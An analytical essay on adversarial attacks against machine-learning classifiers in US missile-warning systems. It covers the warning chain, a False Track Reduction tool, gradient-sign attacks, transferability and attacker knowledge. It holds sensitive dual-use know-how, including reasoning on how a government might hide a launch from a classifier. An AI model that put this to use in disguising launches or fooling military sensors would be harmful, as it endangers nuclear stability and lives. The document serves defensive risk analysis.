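# Adversarial Examples Against Machine-Learning Missile-Warning and Sensor Classifiers

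## How missile warning works and where machine learning is used

A missile-warning system detects ballistic missile launches and reports them to commanders and political leaders in time for them to act. A good deal is publicly known about the American system, which relies on heat-sensing satellites and large ground-based radars. These sensors pick up sunlight, aurora, aircraft and other satellites far more often than missiles, so a large part of the work is distinguishing missiles from everything else. Conventional software and human operators have done this since the Cold War. In the past few years, the US military has begun to add machine-learning programs trained on recorded data.

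A program of this kind is a *classifier*. It takes an input, here measurements of something a sensor has detected, and assigns it to a category such as "missile" or "not a missile". Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a *threshold*. Here, a score above the threshold counts as a launch. A *false alarm* is a report of a launch or an attack when there is none, and a *missed launch* is a real launch that the system fails to report. Lowering the threshold catches more faint or unusual launches but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold can eliminate both errors if some missiles score lower than some patches of glare.

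An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately built to make a trained classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker looks for the change, often a slight one, that moves the classifier's score furthest in the wanted direction. An attacker might want a missile-warning classifier to mistake harmless heat or radar echoes for a launch, or a launch for clutter. No experiment with either attack on an operational missile-warning classifier appears to be public. Anyone judging the danger therefore has to start with where the classifier sits in the warning chain and which other sensors and people check its output.

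### From the exhaust plume to national leaders

A ballistic missile's engines burn only for the first few minutes of flight, when an infrared sensor in orbit can detect their hot exhaust. The first Defense Support Program satellite, launched in 1970, carried such a sensor, and the series watched for Soviet launches and later for Iraqi ones in the 1991 Gulf War. The last two satellites in the series left service in September 2026 (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026). The satellites also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, which are bright in the infrared too. Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), has six satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, and further sensors aboard other satellites in highly elliptical orbits.

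Once the engines cut out, the plume disappears and the missile coasts through space. Ground radars can then detect it when it rises above their horizon. The American early warning radars are in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain, and most of them also track satellites.

Much of what outsiders know about how these pieces fit together comes from a single document, Strategic Instruction 534-16 on missile warning. US Strategic Command, the command responsible for US nuclear forces, issued it in September 2011 and released a redacted copy to the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute's director, Peter Hayes, analysed the 111-page document in July 2026 in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026). He acknowledges that a newer instruction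 may have replaced it and that much of the equipment has changed. The Defense Support Program satellites that it treats as current are now in a graveyard orbit. Hayes argues that the basic design still holds.

In that design, relay stations receive the satellite data and forward them to a Mission Control Station at Buckley in Colorado, where operators turn them into event reports. Strategic reports go to warning centres run by Strategic Command and by NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command for North American air and space defence. NORAD's commander validates and assesses the event and warns both governments. The final recipients include the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Canadian government. Every message goes out twice, over a fast ordinary line and a slower one meant to survive an attack, and the receiving software removes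 the duplicate. If the data lines or computers fail, crews report the event by voice in a set format.

Strategic Command divides missile warning into three roles. *Detection* means picking out a launch, a nuclear explosion or another event of interest from the background, which includes aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. *Discrimination* means separating events that threaten American interests from those that do not, using characteristics such as location and direction of flight. For example, a Russian test launch into a Russian test range is a correct detection, but it is ruled out as a threat at this step. *Notification* means telling the command centres who launched what, when and where.

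In each role, better performance also brings more "anomalous" reports. Strategic Command says the balance is adjustable but concedes that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". This is the same trade-off involved in setting a threshold, and Strategic Command described it before anyone had announced a learned classifier for the job. Machine learning changes how the system calculates a score, but the people who run the system still choose the threshold.

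The instruction also defines types of error, at least for the part of the system that serves regional commanders. A "false report" is a released report of a missile event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release. The crew responsible must immediately send a cancellation message and call a voice conference to withdraw the report. A "mission failure" is an event that met the criteria but that an operator did not release. "Event mistyping" covers reports that give the wrong missile type, which matters because the type prompts particular actions at higher levels of command. These definitions assume that the operator can see the event. If a filter removed a real launch from the screen, the result would be a mission failure in which no operator had made a decision.

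People can stop a bad report at several points. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system must take two separate actions to release a missile message, a rule meant to prevent accidental release. In a crisis or a war, a site commander may drop the second action. After a message is released, staff at the Missile Warning Center use whatever other information they have to work out whether the event is real and what it is, then summarise it for the commands concerned. Hayes cites figures from a 1985 Naval Postgraduate School thesis showing that few events reach the higher levels of review. Conferences to evaluate possible threats had increased fourfold since the late 1970s, and only six events went on to a threat assessment conference, the next level up.

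### Strategic warning and theatre warning

The same satellites and control station serve two kinds of warning, which have opposite policies on error. Strategic warning covers attacks on North America and other attacks grave enough to involve national leaders and nuclear forces. Strategic Command's instruction allows "little room for error" in strategic warning and requires information to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. A false strategic warning could reach a president who has minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons before they are destroyed on the ground.

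Theatre warning concerns shorter-range missiles fired at forces, bases or allies within a region. These missiles arrive quickly, leaving soldiers little time to reach shelter. Regional commanders have therefore adopted what the military calls "assured" warning, where "assured" confusingly refers to speed. Crews send the report by the fastest route, with an estimated time and place of impact, and refine it afterwards. They accept more false reports because a late warning can kill people, while an unnecessary run to a shelter does little harm.

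For a classifier, theatre and strategic warning differ largely in the threshold. A program that scored every track could in principle feed both, with a low threshold for theatre reports and a high one for strategic reports. An attacker would then face two different problems. A false alarm that passed the theatre threshold might stay well below the strategic one, and a launch disguised just well enough to stay below the strategic threshold might still trigger a theatre alert. Whether any American system works this way is not public.

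The regional and strategic networks are also less separate than their two sets of rules suggest. The regional network is formally not part of the strategic one, but they share sensors and ground sites, and Hayes warns that a fault or data-quality problem in the shared part could affect both at once. Hayes worries more that regional incidents now reach a globally centralised warning system within seconds or minutes, whereas the looser Cold War arrangement of linked regional commands would have limited their spread. Hayes also questions the repeated insistence on "unambiguous" information, arguing that real information is normally degraded and that a system designed to expect otherwise is likely to mislead. This criticism seems fair, though the demand for unambiguous reports also explains why the strategic side invests so heavily in a second, independent sensor.

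### Checking heat against radar

*Dual phenomenology* means checking a warning with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects, in practice infrared and radar. A satellite detects the heat of the missile's engines, and some minutes later a ground radar detects radio waves reflected from the missile's body. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can look like an exhaust plume to the infrared sensor, but it gives the radar nothing to track. Likewise, a fault in the radar's software does not create a heat signal for the satellite to detect.

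Strategic Command includes this check in its readiness measures. It defines warning coverage as the system's ability to detect launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles with both types of sensor, and it rates each type separately by the share of the threat area it covers. Coverage of 75% or more is rated green, 25% up to 75% yellow, and less than 25% red. A system can therefore be rated green even if one type of sensor misses up to a quarter of the threat area, and only the other type could confirm a launch from there.

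Dual phenomenology differs from *stereo coverage*, in which two infrared satellites observe the same plume from different angles. Stereo coverage helps the system locate the missile in three dimensions and characterise it better, and the regional network counts as fully capable in an area only if it has stereo coverage of the whole area. Stereo coverage is a weaker check on whether the event is a missile, because both satellites would also detect the heat from other sources, such as a burning fuel depot.

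The value of the radar check depends on the missile's flight time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so radars have a chance to confirm or contradict the satellites before leaders must decide. A short-range missile may land before any second sensor has reported, and theatre warning relies mainly on satellites. Independent checks on a deceived infrared classifier would therefore be strongest in strategic warning and weakest in theatre warning, where false reports also do the least harm. Combining sensors helps much less against an attacker who wants to hide a launch than against one who wants to fake one, because detecting a hidden launch depends on what the system does when its sensors disagree.

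### Classifiers that learn

Engineers were training neural networks on missile data well before the current wave of machine learning. Most of the early work concerned discrimination in the missile-defence sense, which means telling a warhead from the spent rocket, debris and decoys that travel with it. This helps an interceptor hit the right object, but it is a different task from determining whether a launch occurred. The U.S. Space Force describes its new Long Range Discrimination Radar as designed to distinguish lethal objects from non-lethal ones.

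In *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Thrust Termination Debris and Missile Segments* (1998), Resch trained a network to pick out a warhead from missile debris using an interceptor's infrared sensor. From about 100 kilometres away, even a large fragment fills at most one pixel, so the sensor can't make out its shape, and a small hot fragment can look just like a large cool one. The network therefore used the relative brightness of the objects in two infrared bands and how that brightness changed over three seconds, since a dense warhead cools more slowly than an empty fuel tank. Across 90 simulated scenarios, it identified the warhead in 97% of cases, missing about three warheads. In 5% of cases it mistook another object for the warhead.

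Many military aircraft carry small missile-warning systems that detect an incoming missile and trigger countermeasures such as flares. In *Neural network approaches for multi-spectral missile discrimination*, Altinigneli and Gadaleta (2008) compared two neural networks for these systems on simulated missiles laid over recorded backgrounds. They explain that anything the sensor can detect is a potential alarm, so the designer has to choose a threshold that trades the chance of declaring a real threat against the rate of false alarms.

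The machine-learning components relevant to national missile warning are more recent, and the publicly documented ones are American. Russia and China also run early-warning systems, but the American programmes do not show how much those systems rely on machine learning.

### False Track Reduction

The best-documented American component is a tool called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. Warning software joins successive detections into a *track*, which it treats as one moving object. A *false track* looks like a possible missile but comes from something else. In 2022 a team led by Anita McCorvey, a civilian director at the Space Force's procurement arm, Space Systems Command, won an internal competition by proposing to use a trained classifier to remove false tracks. The prize provided $3 million of the project's $5.4 million budget. Northrop Grumman wrote the software.

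*Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), a Space Systems Command announcement, is the source of nearly all the public figures. Personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The project's algorithms, informed by operational logs, examine dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, and classify it as real or false as the data come in. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, they reduced the false tracks by 80% without discarding any real events.

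The features named are properties of a track, so the classifier appears to work from a list of numbers about how something moves. Most of the well-known research on adversarial examples concerns photographs, in which an attacker can alter many thousands of pixels independently. Results about attacks on image classifiers therefore do not automatically apply to classifiers that use track features.

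If one event in 1,201 is real, then 6,500 potential events a month include about 5 real ones and 6,495 false ones. Removing 80% of the false tracks would leave about 1,300 a month. The daily number would fall from about 217 to 43, and the ratio from 1,200 false tracks per real event to 240. Operators would have far fewer tracks to check, but any track that survived the filter would still almost certainly be false.

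The monthly split is best read as an illustration, because five real events a month is suspiciously low. Hayes puts a typical uneventful shift at Buckley at six to 20 missiles, and notes that recent wars have produced hundreds in a day. Even six a day would come to 180 a month, and 6,500 potential events would then include about 35 false ones for each real one, far fewer than 1,200. Perhaps the Space Force's two figures count different things, such as the events that crews follow up and the raw tracks that the software forms. The ratio might also apply to only part of the system. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* attributes the false tracks to the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit.

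The claim that the tool discarded no real events is reassuring, so it needs careful checking. How much it proves depends on how many real events were in the test, which the Space Force has not published. If the test set had the same mix as the monthly traffic, its 100,000 tracks contained about 83 real events. If the tool's true miss rate is *p* and the events are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in 83 events is (1 − *p*)^83, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches roughly 3.5%. A test with no misses is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a filter that discards about one real event in 28.

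The developers may well have done better than that. People who train classifiers on rare events often add extra examples of them, and with 1,000 real launches in the test, the same calculation would lower the upper limit to 0.3%. But launches of the same missile from the same site resemble one another, so they count for less than independent trials. Sodders also does not say whether the team measured the result on tracks held out of training, which greatly affects how far the result can be trusted.

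None of these refinements accounts for an adversary. The logs contain only ordinary launches and clutter, so they can show how often the classifier mistakes a launch for a false alarm by chance, but not how hard it would be for someone to cause that mistake deliberately. The 3.6% limit applies only to natural inputs, and there is no equivalent figure for inputs designed to deceive the classifier.

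Public descriptions of the tool also differ on what happens to a track that the classifier rejects. According to the Sodders announcement, the tool is meant to reduce the number of false events shown to operators, and the study's claim about not "discarding" real events implies that the software discards the others. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the trade outlet C4ISRNET in early 2024 that the software marks a track as probably not a missile but still shows it to an operator, who makes the decision, and added, "I've never heard of replacing the human in these scenarios."

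Both descriptions could be true if the software drops the tracks it scores lowest and passes on the doubtful ones with a label. But the difference is serious for security. If rejected tracks are removed, an adversarial example that gets a real launch rejected hides it from the infrared crew, and the radars become the next chance to catch it. If the tracks stay on the screen, the attacker also has to get past a person, though that person has learned from thousands of earlier cases that the label is nearly always right. Keeping the tracks on the screen also saves less labour, because somebody still has to look at each of the roughly 5,200 tracks a month that the classifier would call false. The claimed benefit fits the first description better.

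The Space Force planned to accept the tool for operations by March 2025, but it is unclear whether it did. Its announcements about missile-warning software later that year concern a much larger programme and do not mention False Track Reduction.

### FORGE and the demand for more

That larger programme, FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), replaces the ground software and equipment behind the warning satellites. Space Systems Command lists four parts: a common software framework, the applications that process sensor data into tracks, a system for commanding the satellites, and the relay ground stations. Space Operations Command, the part of the Space Force that then ran the satellites, reports that the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted the new processing for operations on 23 September 2025. FORGE is meant to handle data from SBIRS and from the newer satellites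 that will follow it in high, medium and low orbits.

The accounts of that delivery differ on machine learning. SciTec (2025), the contractor's own account, describes its processing software as having "AI/ML throughout the stack", with much greater sensitivity as a result. The two official accounts praise the software's speed and accuracy but do not mention machine learning. A contractor announcing a success has reason to use a fashionable term, and the phrase does not show whether learned components decide what counts as a missile or do a lesser task, such as cleaning up images. Still, SciTec was describing its own product, which the Space Force had just accepted. Most likely, some learned processing now runs in American missile warning, in functions that nobody has specified publicly.

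The pressure to use more machine learning comes from the sensors. In Breaking Defense's *A major overhaul is coming in software for missile warning* (2024), a post sponsored by SciTec, the company's David Simenc said that the new satellites produce "more detections, more tracks, more false alarms" than the old ones. Stengel made the same point about sensitivity. A sensor that can detect dimmer missiles also detects dimmer clutter, and once crews can no longer look at everything, a program has to select what they see. Greater sensitivity therefore makes that filter more important and its errors more serious. Simenc expected the software to enter regional operations in 2024 and strategic operations in 2026. That would extend learned processing to strategic warning, which, unlike regional warning, does not tolerate false reports.

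Machine learning is also on its way into the radars, and may already be there. In October 2025 the Missile Defense Agency asked companies about their ability to work on new classification software for the upgraded early warning radars. The agency's *Advanced Object Classification (AOC) 1.1* (2025) describes a package of 37 algorithms that uses machine learning to improve its results against missiles carrying countermeasures. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* places the request in the context of Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned layered missile shield. The agency has already fielded version 1.0, but its notice doesn't make clear whether that version also uses machine learning. The software sorts objects in the middle of their flight to help interceptors, which is a separate task from raising the alarm. But the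 same radars supply the second half of dual phenomenology, and if their warning function came to depend on learned classification, both halves of the check might share a type of weakness that they do not share today.

A September 2026 request from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, goes further than any of these programmes. The unit wants software it calls a Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the software should combine video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of missile and space threats. It should display results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. It would produce "confidence-scored alerts", and somebody must still apply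 a threshold to the scores. The alerts should suit an analyst who takes part in each decision, a person who supervises and can step in, or a fully automated process.

Only the first of these matches what Stengel described two years earlier. Five seconds is enough time for software to fuse several feeds but hardly enough for a person to question the result, so the speed requirement favours the more automated arrangements. The project is still a request for proposals, far from use in a warning centre. Unlike the older programmes, it is also meant to produce an open-source system. An attacker could then study the code, although the parameters learned from classified data might remain secret.

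## How adversarial examples work and what an attacker must know

How much an attacker needs a classifier's learned parameters depends on the method used to find adversarial examples and on how often an example built against one classifier also works against another. Researchers developed the theory mostly on photographs, and it applies to missile warning better than the success rates do.

### A small change across a boundary

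A classifier takes in a list of numbers, x. They may be raw, such as the brightness of each pixel, or derived, such as a speed that other software has calculated from the raw data. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes how a classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each category. The border between two regions is a *decision boundary*. For a missile-warning classifier with a threshold, the boundary is the set of inputs that score exactly at the threshold.

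The attacker starts from an input that the classifier gets right and adds a *perturbation*, δ, to push it across the boundary. If f(x) is the category that the classifier assigns to x, the attacker needs a δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the largest change allowed. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since anyone could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The true category must also stay the same, so a disguised launch must still be a launch.

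*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) describes the usual ways to measure how much an attack changes the inputs: the number of inputs altered, the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, or the largest change to any single input. Many classic attacks limit the largest change, so the attacker can alter every pixel by up to ε. For photographs, a small ε is a proxy for a change that a person would not notice. Track features have no such natural limit, because nobody in the warning centre knows what the numbers would have been without the attack.

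Miller and colleagues add that the attacker must know the true category of the input, a condition researchers usually take for granted. A government hiding its own missile knows this, but an intruder altering sensor data in transit might not know which of the many tracks is the real one.

### Following the gradient

The study of these changes in neural networks grew quickly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They picked a wrong category and looked for the smallest change that would make the network choose it, rather than fixing a limit on the change and looking for an error. Every pixel had to stay within its valid range. A general-purpose optimisation routine found such changes reliably, and on some datasets a person couldn't tell the altered images from the originals. But the routine was slow, and nobody knew why it worked.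 One guess was that networks are so flexible that they learn very irregular boundaries, with small pockets of error close to ordinary images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed nearly the opposite, that networks respond to their inputs too much like straight lines. They also used the idea to build a much faster attack. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a cost, J, which measures how wrong its answers are, and the *gradient* of the cost gives the direction in which it rises fastest. The attacker leaves the parameters, θ, alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input. One calculation gives, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the error. The *fast gradient sign method* then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

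δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where y is the correct category. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and ε set at 0.25. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, though people could still read them easily.

A single step relies on the gradient staying much the same all the way to the limit. The iterated form of the attack takes many small steps instead. It recalculates the gradient after each one and pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value:

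xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is the size of a step and "clip" does the pulling back. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested both forms on 1,000 photographs, allowing each pixel to change by about 6% of its range. Against the network that supplied the gradients, the single step succeeded 49.2% of the time. Ten steps, each a tenth as long, succeeded 99.6% of the time.

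Calculating these gradients exactly requires the network's parameters, so both are *white-box* attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the classifier's structure and parameters.

### Why the number of inputs matters

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the attack using a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its score is w·x, and a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no input may move by more than ε, the attacker changes the score most by moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score changes by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same.

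Whether εmn is a large shift depends on how much scores vary anyway. Suppose that each input has a variance of 1, that the inputs are uncorrelated and that all the weights are the same size. The score then has a variance of nm² and a standard deviation of m√n, so the attack moves it by

εmn / (m√n) = ε√n standard deviations.

With ε at 0.01, an attack moves the score of a classifier with 40 features by 0.06 standard deviations, and the score of one with a million pixels by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move either score by about 0.01 standard deviations. This is why a classifier can remain accurate under natural noise and still fail against a deliberate attack.

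If the scores of real launches follow a bell curve and the threshold sits two standard deviations below their average, the classifier misses 2.3% of launches. A shift of 0.06 standard deviations towards the threshold would raise that to 2.6%, which operators would never notice, while a shift of 10 standard deviations would make it miss almost every launch. False Track Reduction uses dozens of features, so by this reasoning it should be much harder to fool with tiny changes than a classifier that takes raw images.

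This does not prove safety. The 0.01 limit makes sense for photographs, where a larger change might be visible, but an attacker doesn't have to stay within it when the inputs are speeds and altitudes. A shift of two standard deviations, spread evenly across 40 features, changes each one by 2/√40, or about a third of a standard deviation, which would not stand out in any single feature.

The √n rule also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. If the average correlation between pairs of inputs were just 0.01, and the weights had the same sign, natural variation would add up across the inputs as the attacker's changes do. The million-pixel shift would then fall from 10 standard deviations to 0.1. The 40-feature shift would hardly change, at 0.05, so most of the gap between the two classifiers would disappear. If correlated inputs had weights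 of opposite signs, their natural variation would cancel instead, making the attack more effective. The formula helps explain why having many inputs can make a classifier vulnerable, but it is a poor predictor of how vulnerable a particular classifier is.

Few practical classifiers are linear. A decision tree, which is commonly used for tables of features, splits at fixed cut-offs, so a tiny change to one feature can alter the answer if its value is close to a cut-off. A classifier that takes 40 features is also the last step in a process that starts with a sensor image. If an earlier step uses a learned model to pick out detections from pixels, an attack on that model could leave the track classifier with nothing to classify.

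The linear explanation has lost support. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described it as generally accepted. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were markedly less linear along the path from an ordinary image to its altered version than along random directions, the opposite of what the explanation assumes.

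*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes a rival account, developed by Ilyas and others in 2019. It holds that data contain patterns that predict the category well but mean nothing to people, and that attacks work by altering those patterns. To test this, Ilyas and others altered images so that one network would assign them to a wrong category, then trained a new network on those images with the wrong categories as labels. The new network still classified up to 63.3% of ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have carried information about the categories.

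If this account is right, the number of inputs matters less than which patterns the classifier relies on, and a track classifier with 40 features could rely on a fragile pattern just as one with a million could. For example, if most real launches in a training log came from a few test ranges, location would predict the label very well without having anything to do with what makes an object a missile. Machado and colleagues found no fully accepted explanation for adversarial examples in 2020, and a low feature count is reassuring only to the extent that the linear explanation holds.

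### Changes that have to happen in the world

An attacker editing an image file can set each pixel freely, but one outside the warning system's computers has to change the scene or the signal that reaches the sensor. The sensor and software then convert the result into features, so the attacker must find a physically possible event whose features fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary. There are usually far fewer such events than inputs within ε.

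For example, a gradient might show that lowering the measured speed by a certain amount would move a launch below the threshold. The attacker must then either slow the missile down or cause the software to measure its speed wrongly. A slower missile follows a different path, so its later positions and altitudes also change, perhaps raising the score again, and it may no longer reach its target. Many of the 40 features probably describe the same few facts about a flight in different ways, so the attacker cannot set them one by one, as the linear formula assumes.

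The defender can also check the recorded speed against the positions. If an attacker altered only the speed, the two would disagree, and ordinary software could detect the mismatch without machine learning. Miller and colleagues argue that a stronger attack is not always better, contrary to common belief, because larger changes are easier to detect as anomalies. They also think an attacker is less likely to know about a separate detector than about the classifier it protects.

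But physical limits don't keep changes small. A new type of missile could differ from everything in the training data by far more than any ε that researchers use for photographs, even if nobody designed it to deceive a classifier. Far from its training data, a classifier can be wrong with high confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 samples of random noise, it assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above one half, and its average confidence in those answers was 92.8%. A different kind of network, which gives high scores only near examples it has learned, made no such errors, but it generalises poorly, which is a serious drawback when new missiles keep appearing.

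### What knowledge is worth

An attacker's knowledge of a classifier can range from complete to none. Miller and colleagues list what an attacker might learn: which features the classifier uses, what type of classifier it is, how its developers trained it, the settings they chose and the data they used. Someone who knows all of this except the exact training data is making a *grey-box* attack. A *black-box* attacker cannot inspect the classifier, but in most research can still submit inputs and see the outputs.

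An attacker who does not know the classifier's parameters can train a substitute, find adversarial examples for it, and hope that they also fool the real classifier. Examples that fool a different model are said to *transfer*. Szegedy and colleagues observed this in their first experiments. In one test, they trained digit classifiers on separate halves of the data, and perturbations made for one classifier gave another an error rate of only 5.9%. Enlarging the perturbations raised the rate to 43%, so an attacker could make up for missing knowledge with a larger, more visible change.

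Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that fools one model tends to fool the others. They gave examples that had fooled a deep network to a much simpler, nearly linear model. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A rival developer working on the same problem as a secret classifier's developers may therefore arrive at a similar model without any espionage.

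The test most relevant to military secrecy comes from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a small image classifier to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny colour images in ten categories. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, assuming five different levels of attacker knowledge. When the attacker lacked the classifier's parameters, the researchers trained a substitute model using whatever information the attacker still had.

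| What the attacker knows | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, design and training data | 65 | 8% |
| Design and training data | 63 | 10% |
| Design only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

Keeping everything secret preserved 10 percentage points of accuracy, but the classifier was close to useless either way. Random guessing among ten categories would give 10% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Defense Department to protect its parameters and training data, but they concede that knowing them gave the attacker only a minor advantage in their experiment.

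The experiment was simple, and its limits mostly make the ignorant attacker look stronger than a real one would be. It used CIFAR-10, a toy dataset, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its pictures are so alike that an attacker can easily train a close copy of the target. The attacker's "own" data apparently came from CIFAR-10 too, since the team attributes the classifier's modest accuracy partly to splitting the data among several models. The attacker could also alter every pixel digitally. But the team used only a basic one-step attack, although stronger methods were already available. The paper's description of the network is also inconsistent, with 64 hidden layers in the main text and three in a note.

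To imitate an attacker with a different sensor, the team heavily blurred the images used to train the substitute. The attack weakened only slightly, leaving the classifier with 20% accuracy instead of 18%. But blurring is a poor imitation of a different sensor, because a blurred photograph still shows the same object in the same colours, whereas two infrared satellites may record different wavelengths from different orbits at different rates.

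### Transfer in newer experiments

Attacks have improved a great deal since the one-step method. Wang and colleagues compared more than 100 transfer attacks under the same conditions. The basic iterated attack fooled the network used to create its examples 99.6% of the time, a second network of broadly similar design 36.5% of the time, and a *vision transformer*, which is built on quite different principles, 7.5% of the time. The single-step attack transferred better, because the iterated attack's many steps had fitted the example too closely to one model. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), a paper on object recognition in overhead imagery, also describes the classic gradient methods as poor at transfer.

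The best method in the benchmark fooled every undefended network more than 90% of the time, including the vision transformer. Methods of this kind calculate the gradient over many altered copies of the image or the model, which favours changes that do not depend on the particular features of one network. Attacks succeeded much less often when they had to produce a chosen wrong category. The same method's success rate on the vision transformer fell from 90.6% to 13.0%. This difference does not protect a classifier that only separates "missile" from "not a missile", because each input has only one possible wrong category.

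These high rates come from tests in which the substitute and the target used the same training images and the same list of categories, which no real outsider could count on. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that most published transfer tests share this weakness. They gathered about two million images from sources such as Flickr and Google, trained substitutes on a selection of them, and attacked standard networks trained on ImageNet, a well-known public photograph collection. The targets lost between 21 and 61 points of accuracy, depending on the number of substitutes and how many categories each had learned. When the substitutes shared the targets' data and categories, the losses were 58 to 72 points. For similar groups of substitutes, sharing this information increased the loss by roughly 4 to 14 points, close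 to RAND's 10.

Using separate data therefore reduced transfer but didn't prevent it. But both datasets contained photographs of everyday things, and the attacker's images were collected by searching for ImageNet's category names. A government that trained a substitute on its own satellites' recordings of its own missiles would face a much larger mismatch with the target's training data, and Jalwana and colleagues' result doesn't show how well the attack would transfer in that case.

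They also report that two-category classifiers are harder to fool, losing 31 points of accuracy on average, against 50 points for classifiers with 25 categories. This comparison matters for missile warning, but part of the gap may arise because the two-category models had less accuracy to lose before reaching chance. They started at about 92% accuracy and the 25-category models at about 82%. If an attack reduced both to random guessing on a balanced test (50% and 4% accuracy), the two-category models would lose 42 points and the 25-category models 78, even though the attack had worked equally well on each.

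Attacks have also transferred between systems that combine sensors. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) tested patterns against object detectors that use visible and infrared images together. Patterns made for one detector fooled others 59% to 91% of the time. All the detectors used the same two image types from the same drone dataset, so the experiment shows transfer between designs but did not test transfer between sensors. *IAP* (2025), which studies patches meant to be invisible to people, reports that transfer depends on how similar the two networks' designs are and on their relative sizes.

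### Secrecy, scarce launches and simulated data

An average success rate is a poor guide for an attacker who gets one attempt. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Katzir and Elovici that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will transfer to an unseen model. At the 59% success rate reported for the least vulnerable detector, a government that relied on an adversarial example to conceal an attack would have about a two in five chance of being caught.

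Most black-box attackers in research improve their odds by submitting inputs to the model and observing its outputs. The black-box version of *IAP* uses up to 12,000 such queries. Against a warning satellite, each query would be a physical event that the sensor could detect, and the output would stay inside a classified network. I therefore don't think query-based attacks are the main weakness of a secret warning classifier, at least while it stays secret.

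 Hiding the answers probably does more for the defender than hiding the design.

Keeping a classifier's design secret may not protect it. Miller and colleagues repeat the standard warning in computer security that secrecy is unreliable protection, because insiders can leak the design and intruders can steal it. Zhang and colleagues note that developers tend to use the same few methods for a given task, so an attacker can guess much of the design. An attacker also does not need to foresee the exact input, such as the cloud and sunlight behind a particular launch. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that one fixed perturbation can fool a network on most natural images and often works on other networks too.

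Launch data are scarce for both sides. The defender has its own sensors' recordings but few examples of any one foreign missile, and none of a missile that has never flown. The attacker knows its own missile in detail but has to guess how it appears to the defender's sensors and software. A government with its own warning satellites can guess better than one without.

Scarce training data may also make a classifier easier to fool. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence in which the defender trains several models, deploys one and keeps the rest in reserve. If an attacker steals the deployed model, the defender switches to a reserve, which reduces the attacker's white-box attack to a weaker black-box one. But the defender has to divide the training data among the models. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, kept only 10% to 12% accuracy under the black-box attack, against 18% for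 a single model trained on all of it. Some of that difference may be because the weaker models would make more mistakes even without an attack. This defence looks like a bad fit for a warning classifier, because there are so few real launches to divide among the models.

Training every reserve model on the full data would avoid the loss but leave the models more alike. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on the same digit images from different random starting points and combined their predictions. The combined predictions were still wrong on 87.9% of the examples designed to fool just one of the twelve.

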